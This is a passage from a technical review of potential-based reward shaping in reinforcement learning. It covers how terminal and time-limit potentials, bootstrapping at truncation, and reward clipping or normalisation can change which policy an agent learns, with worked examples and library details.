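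The potentials in this example are unrealistically large, but the effect depends only on how their difference compares with the difference in task reward. If the worse goal gives d less reward, shaping reverses the preference once the worse goal's potential is higher by more than d/γ. In a task that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, with γ = 0.99, a gap of 1.02 is enough. A designer who measures potential in grid steps can produce such a gap without noticing. For example, if a building has two exits and the potential is the closeness to the main one, the side exit has a low potential even if the task gives more reward for using it.

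### The repairs of 2010

The thesis proposes giving no shaping reward for a step into a goal. This works in the three-state example because the only step there leads into a goal, so the agent again compares 0 with 100.

Grześ withdrew this repair in 2017 because the states just before the goals can differ in potential in the same way. If a state p1 with potential 1000 comes before g1, and a state p2 with potential 10 comes before g2, the agent needs two steps to finish. On the way to g1, it collects 0.9 × 1000 = 900 for entering p1 and nothing for the last step. On the way to g2, it collects 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering p2 and then the task reward of 100, which is worth 90 after discounting, for a total of 99.

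| Treatment of the last step (γ = 0.9) | Return via p1 to g1 | Return via p2 to g2 |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping at all | 0 | 90 |
| No shaping reward on the last step | 900 | 99 |
| Potential of 0 at the goal | 0 | 90 |

The repair fails because it removes both parts of the last step's shaping reward, γΦ(s_N) and −Φ(s_{N−1}). Removing γΦ(s_N) is right, but −Φ(s_{N−1}) is needed to cancel the potential that the agent collected on entering s_{N−1}. Without it, the telescoping stops one state early, and the boundary term becomes γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}). In this example the fault is worse than before. The agent now prefers g1 at every discount factor above 0, because γ multiplies all the amounts involved and 1000 is more than 110. Code that skips the line adding F when the episode is over has the same fault.

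The thesis also contains a lesser-known proposal, which leaves F alone and changes the learner. Learners normally set the value of a terminal state to 0. Grześ suggested setting it to −Φ(g) in the shaped task. When the agent steps from s into g, the learner then computes r + γΦ(g) − Φ(s) + γ × (−Φ(g)), and the goal's potential cancels out. According to the thesis, this repair works only for γ = 1, and in the two-goal example the policy would still be wrong for γ below 89/99. That figure comes from comparing 1000 − 1000γ with 110 − 10γ, which discounts the value of the goal but not the potential in F. If both are discounted, the repair works for any discount factor. It also agrees with the original theorem, since −Φ(g) is the total shaping reward the agent would have collected by staying in the goal forever. The drawback is that the programmer has to change the learner, whereas shaping is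 usually implemented in the environment.

### Zero potential where the trajectory ends

The 2017 rule requires Φ(s_N) = 0 for the state in which a trajectory stops. The boundary term then vanishes, so U_Φ(s̄) = U(s̄) − Φ(s_0) for every trajectory, regardless of its length or final state. On the last step, the agent receives its task reward plus F = −Φ(s_{N−1}).

After k steps, an agent that started at potential 0 has received discounted shaping rewards totalling γ^k Φ(s_k). If it then reaches a terminal state with potential 0, the last shaping reward cancels that total. Take a path with potentials 0, 4 and 8 that ends in such a state, with γ = 0.9. The shaping rewards are 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6, then 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, then −8. After discounting they are 3.6, 2.88 and −6.48, which add up to 0. If the potentials fall to −4 and −8 instead, the signs are reversed, so the agent loses 6.48 along the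 way and gets it back at the end. Grześ describes this as neutralising whatever potential the agent has built up before the end. He connects it with the older failures of naive bonuses, under which an agent lost nothing by leaving a rewarding place.

The potential is set to zero only at the end of a trajectory, so if one episode stops in a state and another passes through it, the state has potential 0 in the first and can keep its usual potential in the second. The potential can therefore vary between episodes, which is permissible because Devlin and Kudenko had already shown that potentials may change over time. Grześ also applied the rule to episodes cut off by a time limit, which raise complications of their own. A negative potential makes the final shaping reward a bonus for ending the episode, whether the outcome is good or bad. Researchers later measured extra deaths from this effect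 in agents that had not finished learning.

One slide from Grześ's talk at the 2017 conference in São Paulo summarizes this history. It lists the 1999 condition as F(goal, ·) = 0, which applies to transitions out of the goal, and the condition in his thesis as F(s, goal) = 0, which applies to transitions into it. The slide gives Φ(goal) = 0 as the necessary condition.

### The proof by flows

The linear-programming proof for discounted tasks, in which the potentials cancel because visits are conserved, has a counterpart for undiscounted tasks that end. A policy in such a task is like water flowing through pipes. One unit enters at the start, and in every state between the start and the goals, as much flows out as flows in. The unit leaves through the goals, and the share leaving through each goal is the probability that the policy finishes there.

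The intermediate states' potentials cancel, as in the discounted proof. The agent leaves the start state one more time than it enters it, so −Φ(s_0) remains. (The last line of Grześ's derivation omits this term, but it is the same for every policy.) The agent never leaves a goal, so each goal's potential also remains, multiplied by the probability of ending there.

In the two-goal example, let p be the probability that a policy goes to g1. The expected task reward is 100(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. Shaping adds 1000p + 10(1 − p), so the expected total is 110 + 890p, which is highest at p = 1.

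The proof also shows when a non-zero potential does no harm. If all goals have the same potential C, shaping adds C multiplied by the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so every policy gains C and their order stays the same. Klassen's slides contain such a case, an undiscounted loop of states with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in which the single goal also has a potential of 9. This exception depends on every policy finishing. A policy that never reaches a goal doesn't gain C, so it keeps its place in the order only if the task penalizes it enough, for example with a negative reward for each step.

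### A shared constant in discounted tasks

The exception does not hold when γ is below 1. An agent that finishes after N steps receives γ^N C, which depends on N even when C is the same everywhere. This term shrinks as N grows, so a positive C rewards ending early and a negative C rewards ending late.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the start state has potential 0, and there are two exits. Exit A is one step away and gives a reward of 5. Exit B is four steps away, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729 and its potential by 0.9⁴ = 0.6561.

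| Payment at B | Shared potential C | Return at A | Return at B | Better exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.83 | B |
| 8 | 10 | 14.00 | 12.39 | A |
| 6 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.37 | A |
| 6 | −10 | −4.00 | −2.19 | B |

When the reward at B is 8, a shared potential above about 3.4 makes the agent choose the wrong exit. In the last row, both exits earn less than 0 after shaping. If the agent can avoid them, it does best to keep walking forever, which earns 0, even though it could earn 5 in the original task with a single step.

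Terminal states can end up sharing a non-zero potential by accident. Müller and Kudenko add a constant C to the potential function to correct the signs of small shaping rewards. If a program applied this shift to terminal states too, a goal potential of 0 would become C. To prevent this, the code has to set the terminal potential to zero after applying the shift.

When the only objective is to reach a single goal quickly, as in the chains in Grześ's thesis, a positive C merely strengthens an existing incentive.

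### Several agents

Grześ extended the argument to tasks with several agents, where the guarantee concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko and, independently, Lu and colleagues had proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria. According to Grześ, Lu and colleagues mention the condition on terminal states without justifying it, and Devlin and Kudenko do not consider it.

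His example is a coordination game with two steps. In the first, agent 1 alone chooses between a safe branch, which always ends with a payoff of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents choose between two actions, and the payoff is 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. No equilibrium ends with −10, because agent 1 could have taken the safe branch.

If the −10 state has a potential of M and all other states have a potential of 0, then without discounting, that ending gives the agents a return of M − 10. When M is above 20, this is more than the 10 for coordinating, so neither agent gains by changing its action, and failing to coordinate becomes an equilibrium. If the game continued forever and γ were below 1, the same potential would not change the equilibria.

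### Terminal potentials that steer exploration

The boundary term also has a legitimate use, which Grześ found in the work of Asmuth and colleagues. They had applied shaping to R-max, a model-based algorithm that treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has tried it a set number of times. When R-max plans, it optimistically assumes that every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state with the highest value the task could offer, so it favors unexplored parts of the task until it has learned enough. An unknown state is therefore terminal for planning purposes, because the imagined trajectory stops there.

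Asmuth and colleagues argued that shaping preserves this optimism only if the potential is admissible, meaning that it is never lower than the true optimal value in any state. Grześ traced this requirement to a term that Asmuth and colleagues had mistakenly added to the shaped return, and proved that a weaker condition is enough. Real terminal states need a potential of 0, unknown states need a potential of at least 0, and all other states can have any potential. Adding a non-negative amount to an unexplored ending cannot make it look worse than it would without shaping, so the algorithm stays optimistic.

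If the unknown states had potential 0 too, shaping would have no effect on where R-max explores, however well the other potentials were chosen. Those potentials cancel, so only the boundary term affects a planner that solves its model exactly. If γ = 0.9 and two unknown states with potentials of 8 and 2 are each three steps away, the planner values reaching the first 0.729 × 6 = 4.37 more than reaching the second, so it goes there first. Once R-max has tried that state often enough, the imagined trajectories no longer stop there, so its potential cancels like any other and the preference disappears.

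### Keeping the boundary term on purpose

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, raise a related objection to the zero rule for model-free learners. They consider tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Under the zero rule, every trajectory from s_0 that misses the goal has the same return, −Φ(s_0), so an agent that has not yet reached the goal cannot tell from its returns which attempt came closest.

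In their main experiment, episodes last at most 70 steps and γ is 0.98, so the boundary term at the time limit has a weight of 0.98^70, about 0.243. Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 in a room near the goal. Under the zero rule, an episode that runs out of time has a return of −0.5 whether it ends at the start or in that room. With the potentials left in, the return is about −0.38 if it ends at the start and −0.28 if it ends in the room.

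Even under the zero rule, shaping encourages a learner that updates after every step to move toward the goal. But the subtraction at the end of each failed episode gradually spreads backwards through the learner's value estimates and weakens this encouragement. Cipollone and colleagues want an exploration bias that persists, and they accept that shaping may then change the optimal policy, which is why they call the shaped task "biased".

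The potential comes from a simplified copy of the task. In a map of eight rooms, for instance, the simplified version has one state for each room, and its actions move the agent between connected rooms. The program first solves this smaller problem, then uses the optimal value of each room as the potential of every cell in it. It can stack several levels, from the coarsest to the most detailed.

In this kind of task, the simplified problem assigns the goal a value of 0 because no more reward can be earned after reaching it. The deliberate non-zero potentials therefore matter only for episodes that end elsewhere, which in the map of rooms are those that run out of time. This keeps the bias fairly mild. A goal reached within 70 steps contributes at least 0.98^69, or 0.248, to the return, while the boundary term of a failed episode is at most 0.243, since no room has a value above 1. Any success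 therefore still earns a higher return than any failure from the same start, but the bias affects how the agent ranks its failures and what risks it takes. The two-goal example shows that this ordering is not guaranteed for other tasks and potentials.

### Two learners on the same experience

To recover the original optimum, Cipollone and colleagues run two copies of the learning algorithm at once. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. After each step, the other receives the same states and action but only the task's own reward. When training ends, they keep only the second copy's policy.

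This works if the algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn the optimal policy from experience generated by a different policy. Q-learning, which updates each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, is off-policy. The biased task and the original have the same states and actions, so a policy that explores one also explores the other. As long as every action keeps some positive probability in every state, the unshaped copy converges to the original optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity. The potential affects how soon useful experience arrives, but not what the copy converges to.

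The method does not carry over directly to PPO, which learns from the behaviour of its own current policy. The condition on exploration is also easy to break in practice. In the group's smaller, four-room map, the probability of a random action falls to 0 by the end of training, at which point the proof strictly no longer applies.

They also derive a limit on how much the agent would lose by following the biased policy in the original task:

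loss ≤ 2n(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)².

Here n is the number of states in the simplified problem, and ν measures how much the true values differ among the cells through which the agent can enter a neighbouring region. It is 0 if each pair of rooms shares a single doorway. The biased and the original optimal policy may differ in the probability of leaving a room for a given neighbour after a given number of steps, and ε is the largest such difference.

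The formula shows what a good simplification needs, but it gives a very weak numerical guarantee. With eight rooms, γ = 0.98, ν = 0 and an ε of only 0.01, it allows a loss of 400 in a task where the highest possible return is 1. The bound falls below 1 only if ε is under 0.000025. It also assumes that the two policies are similar, which is much of what a designer wants to find out. The assurance that the original optimum survives comes from the second learner rather than from this bound.

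### What the experiments found

Cipollone and colleagues averaged ten runs on the map of eight rooms, where each move had a 4 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. Plain Q-learning did not converge within 300,000 steps. When the shaped copy chose the actions, the unshaped copy steadily reached the optimum. It did so sooner than Delayed Q-learning, a variant with a proven limit on the experience it needs, even when its total included the steps spent solving the simplified problem.

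They then compared the two treatments of the final state, using the same potential and settings for 290,000 steps. One version set the potential to zero at the end of each episode and the other did not. The version with non-zero potentials learned noticeably faster. Both curves show the unshaped copy, so the difference comes from the quality of the exploration, not a change in the task that the final policy solves. The returns early in training fit the explanation, since only the non-zero version gave different failed episodes different returns. The comparison covers only one map and one potential, and the group published it as curves, without numbers for the size of the gain.

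They also tested simplified maps with errors. One showed a passage from a distant region straight to the goal where the real map had none, and another added a second false passage. Each error slowed learning, but the unshaped copy still converged to the right policy and did better than an agent without any guidance.

The hardest task used a simulated robot with continuous position and speed. It had to visit two rooms in order, enter each if the door was open, and interact with the person inside if there was one. The learner was a Dueling DQN, which does Q-learning with a neural network. Over five runs, shaping with values from a grid version of the task shortened the training episodes compared with the same network without shaping. But the curve for the shaped agent plots the copy that learned from the biased rewards. The experiment therefore shows faster learning in the biased task, but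 not how well a neural network recovers the original optimum from the same experience.

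## 2016 to 2025: time limits and finite horizons

Most training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has finished. Grześ requires a potential of zero in the state where the episode stops, as in a goal, and Müller and Kudenko follow him. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero in goals and in lava but leave it unchanged at the time limit. Either choice can be correct, depending on whether the learner bootstraps from the last state.

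### Ending a task and interrupting it

A time limit can be part of the task, as in a five-minute game where only the points scored before time runs out count. It can also be added just to help training. For example, a designer who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may reset it every thousand steps so that it practises from more varied positions. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues worked out how a learner should treat each case.

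If the task ends at time T, the return stops with the last reward before T, and the last state is an ordinary terminal state. If the program interrupts the task, which is called truncation, the agent could have kept earning rewards, so the return from step t has one more term, γ^(T−t) V(s_T). On the last step, a temporal-difference learner should therefore move its estimate towards r if the task ended and towards r + γV(s_T) if the program truncated it.

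Many programs use r alone in both cases. Pardo and colleagues show the effect in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of −1, standing still gives 0, and episodes stop after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time, and treated the limit as the end of the task, went to the nearest goal if it could still reach it and otherwise stood still. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the goal worth 50, which is right if the task has no limit. The standard agent, which could not see the remaining time and did not bootstrap at the limit, always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it. This is wrong whether or not the task has a limit.

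The standard agent goes wrong because its value table mixes updates that bootstrap with updates that don't. In a cell that isn't next to a goal, one update in three comes from the last step of an episode and doesn't bootstrap, so the value settles at −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbour). A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. By this formula, cells two, three and four steps away are worth about 31, 20 and 12, even though an agent that starts four steps away can't reach the goal in a three-step episode.

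Pardo and colleagues found large effects in experiments with simulated robots. They trained PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. An agent that was given the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gains distance but would end in a fall. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million. In another task, a ball pushed a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than standard PPO.

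Bootstrapping at the time limit also helped agents that train on stored past steps. Without it, how often a state seems to end the episode depends on the agent's current policy. An agent that never leaves its first state sees the episode end there once every T steps, while an agent that always moves away never sees it end there. Stored steps therefore become misleading as the policy changes. In a grid with a limit of 200 steps, Q-learning without bootstrapping did much worse with a larger replay buffer, whereas with bootstrapping the buffer's size made almost no difference.

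### Which potential belongs at the cut

None of these experiments used a potential, but the same distinction resolves the disagreement about Φ. In a correctly shaped task, the learner's estimates are V − Φ instead of V. Shaping is harmless at a cut if it also lowers the learner's target for the last step before the cut, from s_{T−1} to s_T, by Φ(s_{T−1}).

A learner that does not bootstrap has the unshaped target r. With shaping, its target is

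r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}).

The leftover term γΦ(s_T) acts as a reward for being in s_T when time runs out, as in the example of two goals with different potentials. Setting Φ(s_T) to zero removes this term.

A learner that bootstraps has the unshaped target r + γV(s_T). With shaping, and with the potential left in place, its target is

r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}) + γ(V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)) = r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}).

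When the learner bootstraps from s_T at a time limit, it is correct to keep the γΦ(s_T) term in the shaping reward, because the learner's value estimate for s_T already contains −Φ(s_T) and the two cancel once the estimate is discounted. If the code sets the potential to zero at s_T, only the term from the estimate remains, and the target is wrong by −γΦ(s_T).

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step forever in a state with a potential of 80, and γ is 0.99. The state is worth 100, so an agent trained with shaping should estimate its value as 100 − 80 = 20.

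| Learner at the cut | Potential at the cut | Shaped target | Shaped target plus 80 | Target without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not bootstrap | zero | −79 | 1 | 1 |
| does not bootstrap | unchanged | 0.2 | 80.2 | 1 |
| bootstraps | unchanged | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| bootstraps | zero | −59.2 | 20.8 | 100 |

When a time limit cuts off an episode, the last state's potential must be treated the same way as its value. If the learner sets that value to zero, the potential must also be zero, but if it uses its own estimate, the state must keep its usual potential. Methods that learn from complete returns, without estimating the last state's value, also need a potential of zero there.

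Both sides' papers are consistent with this rule. Grześ states in his background section that learners must set the value of the last state to zero, whether the episode ended in a terminal state or at a terminal time. Müller and Kudenko also assume that terminal states have Q-values of zero, and they extend this to truncation. They argue that shaping normally subtracts a state's potential on the next step, but the final state, s_T, has no next step. A bootstrapping learner does subtract that potential, through its value estimate for s_T. Khabibullaev and Dandekar rely on this when they list correct bootstrapping at the time limit among the conditions for their critic identity.

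In the second row of the table, the target of 80.2 is much closer to the true value of 100 than the 1 that the learner would use without shaping. The unchanged potential replaces the missing estimate, so a good guess can improve a learner that wrongly ignores the future. Cipollone and colleagues kept the potential at the end of failed episodes for a similar benefit. But the learner then depends on the quality of the guess, because the theorem no longer guarantees that a bad one will leave the optimal policy unchanged.

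For bootstrapping learners, the cancellation works only if the estimate for s_T has moved to V − Φ. The agent never acts in states that it reaches only on the last step of an episode, so a tabular learner never updates their values. Their estimates stay at the starting value, usually 0, and γΦ(s_T) is not cancelled. A neural network has to extrapolate to such states, with uncertain results. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and recommend varying the starting states, so that a state at the end of one episode can occur in the middle of another.

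### An error that recurs in every episode

Setting the potential to zero at a time limit can change which policy a bootstrapping learner prefers. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the agent's first step takes it to room X or room Y, where it then stays. Room X gives a reward of 1 per step and has a potential of 10. Room Y gives a reward of 0.95 per step, and both it and the start state have a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the rooms are worth 100 and 95, so X is better.

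In X, the agent takes 99 steps per episode, and setting the potential to zero on the last step reduces its reward by 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. A critic without the time step as an input spreads this loss over all 99 steps, at 0.1 per step. Because the learner bootstraps past every time-limit cutoff, its value estimate includes the 0.1 loss at every future step, for a discounted total of 10. The learned value of X, after adding back the potential, falls from 100 to 90, and the agent chooses Y.

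This error shrinks only in proportion to 1/T. With episodes of 1,000 steps, X still loses about 1, a tenth of its potential.

The rule also affects Müller and Kudenko's method of adding a constant to the potential. They warn that the method is less suitable for short episodes, in which truncation is more common, because zeroing the shifted potential adds a large reward or penalty at each truncation. A learner that bootstraps should keep the potential there instead. The shift then changes the last step before a truncation by the same small amount as any other step, though it still adds the large reward or penalty at real terminal states.

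### The size of the leftover

If the code doesn't set the final potential to zero when it should, the shaped return from the start of the episode contains γ^T Φ(s_T). In 2016, Eck and colleagues studied planners that look a limited number of steps ahead, and proved policy invariance only in the limit of an infinite horizon, where this term vanishes. The table gives the factor that multiplies the last potential.

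| Steps until the cut | Factor with γ = 0.99 | Factor with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 324 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1 |

Discounted to the start of the episode, the leftover is substantial after 100 steps, small after 324 and negligible after 1,000. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, with their limit of 324 steps, the leftover changes the difference between any two policies' returns by at most 0.08 times the largest potential.

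These figures understate the problem, because an agent chooses its actions from its current state. The factor is γ^k in a state k steps before the cutoff, and it is at least 0.37 throughout the last 100 steps of an episode of any length.

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal worth 1, its current state has a potential of 5, and the goal has a potential of 0. At the time limit, the learner does not bootstrap and the code leaves the potential unchanged. Finishing gives a return of 1 − 5 = −4. Waiting out the remaining k steps gives 5γ^k − 5, which is better whenever γ^k is above 0.2. With γ = 0.99, this is true throughout the last 160 steps, so an agent that observes the time remaining and arrives in those steps will wait instead of finishing.

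Ten steps before the time limit, waiting has a return 3.5 higher than the correct action. Discounted to the start of a 1,000-step episode, this difference is about 0.00017, so a programmer who compared only returns from the start would hardly notice it. The agent still learns the wrong action near the time limit, particularly with the usual form of PPO, which gives late steps as much weight as early ones. An untrained agent is also likely to arrive late if it arrives at all.

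Even when discounted to the start of the episode, a leftover of 0.04 can be large relative to the task reward. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324). Success at step 300 therefore gives 0.17, or about 0.008 after discounting to the start, which is a fifth of the leftover from a potential of 1. Their PPO agent bootstraps at the time limit, so a well-trained critic cancels the leftover. However, the leftover remains in the raw returns and would affect a method that used them to select policies.

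### When the task really ends at T

In a task with a real time limit, the best action can depend on the time left. Pardo and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a slow queue. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place 50 per cent of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time, causes a crash 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise leaves it in place. If the exit is one place ahead and one step remains, overtaking is better because it reaches the exit with probability 0.8, against 0.5 for staying. With two steps left, staying first and then overtaking if needed succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so it is better to stay first.

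The full state of such a task is the agent's situation plus the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues picture it as a stack of T copies of the task, where each action leads to the next copy and the last copy leads to a terminal state. A learner should not bootstrap at the end, so the potential there has to be zero. Before the end, the potential may depend on the time left, since that is part of the state. This can make it more useful, because a goal ten steps away is worth approaching with twenty steps left but not with five.

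Another of their examples has two states. The agent can stay in A for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1, but B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the very last step. Suppose γ is 1 and a designer, knowing B is a trap, gives A a potential of 0 and B a potential of −3. If the code keeps B's potential at −3 when the episode ends, jumping on the last step earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent never jumps. If the code sets the final potential to zero, the same jump earns 1.

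Treating this limit as a truncation would cause a different error. With γ = 0.99, a learner that bootstrapped from B would count an endless penalty worth −100, discount it by one step to −99, and value the last jump at 1 − 99 = −98. No potential that satisfies the theorem would correct this, because the learner would be solving the wrong task even without shaping.

An agent that cannot observe the time remaining cannot learn to jump at the last moment. With ten steps, its best policy is to stay in A. Shaping with a final potential of zero preserves the ranking of the policies available to such an agent, but it also preserves the mistakes the agent makes because it cannot observe the time. In the grid with two goals, correctly shaped Q-learning would end with the standard agent's values minus the potentials, and would still move towards goals it had no time to reach.

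Shaping can at first make learning harder for an agent that doesn't observe the remaining time. The same move from s to s′ earns a shaping reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in the middle of an episode and −Φ(s) at the end. If Φ(s′) is 5 and γ is 0.99, the two rewards differ by 4.95, and the agent can't tell from its input which one it will get. Adding the remaining time to the input resolves this. Pardo and colleagues did so for PPO on 19 robot-control tasks, without potentials, and report significantly better and more stable performance. The benefit was clearest with γ = 1, where the performance of PPO without the remaining time often collapsed.

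Some tasks mix the two kinds of limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat step 324 as a truncation, but their reward for reaching the goal falls with every step, to 0.1 at the limit. The value of a position therefore depends on the time step, which their agent does not observe. When the critic bootstraps at the limit, it uses an average over visits at earlier steps, when reaching the goal would have given a larger reward. Keeping the potential at the limit is right for this learner because it adds no further error, but the learner's estimate there is questionable with or without shaping.

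### What the libraries do

Gymnasium is a widely used library of environments with a standard interface. Until version 0.26 of its predecessor, Gym, the step function returned a single flag called "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. The reason for the reset was in a separate dictionary that many programmers overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, the one by TensorFlow Agents, handled truncation correctly.

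Gymnasium's step function now returns two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because programmers would then have had no prompt to correct it. According to the foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a learner should bootstrap after a truncation but not after a termination. A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and the agent must then observe the remaining time. Gymnasium has a wrapper that adds the current time step to the observation.

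Programmers can still get this wrong with the standard time-limit wrapper, which issues the "truncated" signal (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*). If a programmer uses it to implement a five-minute game, a learner that follows the signal will bootstrap past the end of the game. The environment itself should return "terminated" in that case.

The PPO implementation that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used does bootstrap at time limits. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, the program checks whether a time limit ended the episode and, if so, adds γ times the critic's value of the final observation to the last reward. A shaping wrapper for this code should therefore set the next potential to zero only when "terminated" is true. If it also does so when a time limit ends the episode, it introduces the error −γΦ(s_T).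 When the agent reaches a terminal state on the last permitted step, "terminated" and "truncated" can both be true, and the wrapper must treat the episode as terminated.

PPO also cuts episodes less visibly, because it collects a fixed number of steps before each update, 128 per environment in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's settings, and this batch often ends mid-episode. Stable-Baselines3 bootstraps there too, so the final state's potential must be kept. Applying Grześ's rule wherever the data stops would set that potential to zero and introduce an error whenever a batch ends mid-episode.

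When several environments run in parallel, the program resets each one as soon as its episode ends, so the new observation belongs to the next episode. A shaping layer needs to read the old episode's last observation from a separate entry, as Stable-Baselines3 does. If it uses the new observation instead, it computes Φ for the wrong state, and the last reward is off by γ times the difference between the two potentials.

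Other implementations treat truncation like termination, so they need a potential of zero at both. In *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*, Josh00-Lu proposed adding the missing bootstrap at truncation to CleanRL, another collection of algorithms. One user replied that CleanRL had consistently done much worse than Stable-Baselines3 on one environment and matched it after the same change. A programmer who moves a shaping wrapper between an implementation with this bootstrap and one without it also has to change the potential the wrapper uses at truncation.

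Handling timeouts correctly does not always improve results. *MountainCar v0 Regression Investigation*, an informal note on a drop in DQN's performance, reports that learning worked again after the programmers stopped treating timeouts separately from other episode endings. They attributed this to their particular settings. This change also affects which potential is correct at a timeout, so anyone who tries the same fix with shaping also has to set the potential to zero there.

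## From 2013: clipped, scaled and shifted rewards in deep learning

Potentials cancel only if the learner receives every shaping reward at its exact size. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, often changes that size because many programs clip, scale or centre rewards before the learner receives them. Some of these operations preserve policy invariance, but others can make an agent cycle through the same states even when its shaping rewards were correctly designed.

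### Why programs alter rewards

The practice of altering rewards in deep learning began with agents that learned to play Atari games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the same network and learning rate for seven games with very different scores. During training, the program replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This limited the size of the errors the network learned from, but the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In the full set of 57 games, the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

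Networks are sensitive to scale because of how they update their weights. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, calculate that doubling the values a network must predict quadruples the usual updates to its lower layers. They also describe the effect of clipping in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points but the clipped agent receives 1. The agent therefore learns to score often, whatever the points are worth, and sometimes plays qualitatively differently.

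Policy-gradient programs more often divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. PyTorch's *Debugging RL* recommends either keeping rewards between −1 and 1 or normalising them with a running mean and standard deviation, because otherwise large rewards outweigh small ones and the value estimates become huge.

### Clipping

If an agent moves around a ring of four states with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, the shaping rewards for one lap without discounting are +1, +1, +1 and −3, which add up to 0. If the program clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the −3 becomes −1 and the total for each lap becomes 2.

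Clipping causes the same problem when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, the correct shaping rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and −3, and their discounted sum is still 0. After clipping, a lap earns 1.94, and an agent that circles forever collects about 49. Clipping also limits the reward for the step into a goal to 1, so the agent earns far more by circling than by leaving the ring for an adjacent goal.

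An agent earns a net reward by circling the ring because the potential rises gradually and drops all at once. Clipping leaves the small gains unchanged but shrinks the large loss that should cancel them. An agent that circles in the opposite direction, from 0 to 3 and then down in single steps, loses 2 per lap.

Setting the potential to zero at terminal states creates the same kind of drop. Suppose an agent climbs from potential 0 to 10 in ten steps and then enters a terminal state that gives no task reward. Without discounting or clipping, it collects 10 and then loses 10. Clipping reduces the loss to 1, so the agent keeps 9. If another path has potential 0 throughout and ends with a task reward of 1, the agent prefers the path with no task reward, even though the designer followed Grześ's rule.

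The form of clipping matters more for shaping rewards than for game scores. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), the better-known Atari agent of 2015 clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, whereas the 2013 agent kept only their signs. The two methods give the same result for whole-number game scores, but most shaping rewards are fractions. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, an agent that stands still at a potential of −1 receives 0.01 per step, and one that moves a cell closer to the goal along the shortest path receives about 0.09. Clipping at 1 leaves both rewards unchanged, but taking the sign turns both into 1, so standing still earns as much as moving closer to the goal. Sign clipping is still used, for example in the Atari experiments of *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026).

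Clipping does no harm if every shaped reward is already within the limits. When the only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a potential between 0 and 1 guarantees this, but with a potential between −1 and 0, shaped rewards can exceed the limits. For example, from a state with a potential of −0.5, a step into the goal gives a reward of 1.5 and a step into a pit gives 0.5. Clipping reduces the first to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the goal's advantage over the pit shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

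A programmer can avoid these problems by clipping the task reward before adding F. The agent still learns the clipped version of the game, but shaping doesn't distort it further.

### Dividing by a number that moves

Dividing all rewards by a fixed positive number σ is harmless, because the result is the scaled task shaped with the potential Φ/σ.

A running standard deviation changes during training. Let σ_t be the divisor at step t. The agent receives γΦ(s_t)/σ_{t−1} on arriving in s_t and gives back Φ(s_t)/σ_t on leaving it. If the divisor has changed in between, the two no longer cancel, and the discounted shaping rewards add up to

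γ^T Φ(s_T)/σ_{T−1} − Φ(s_0)/σ_0 + the sum of γ^t Φ(s_t)(1/σ_{t−1} − 1/σ_t) for t from 1 to T − 1.

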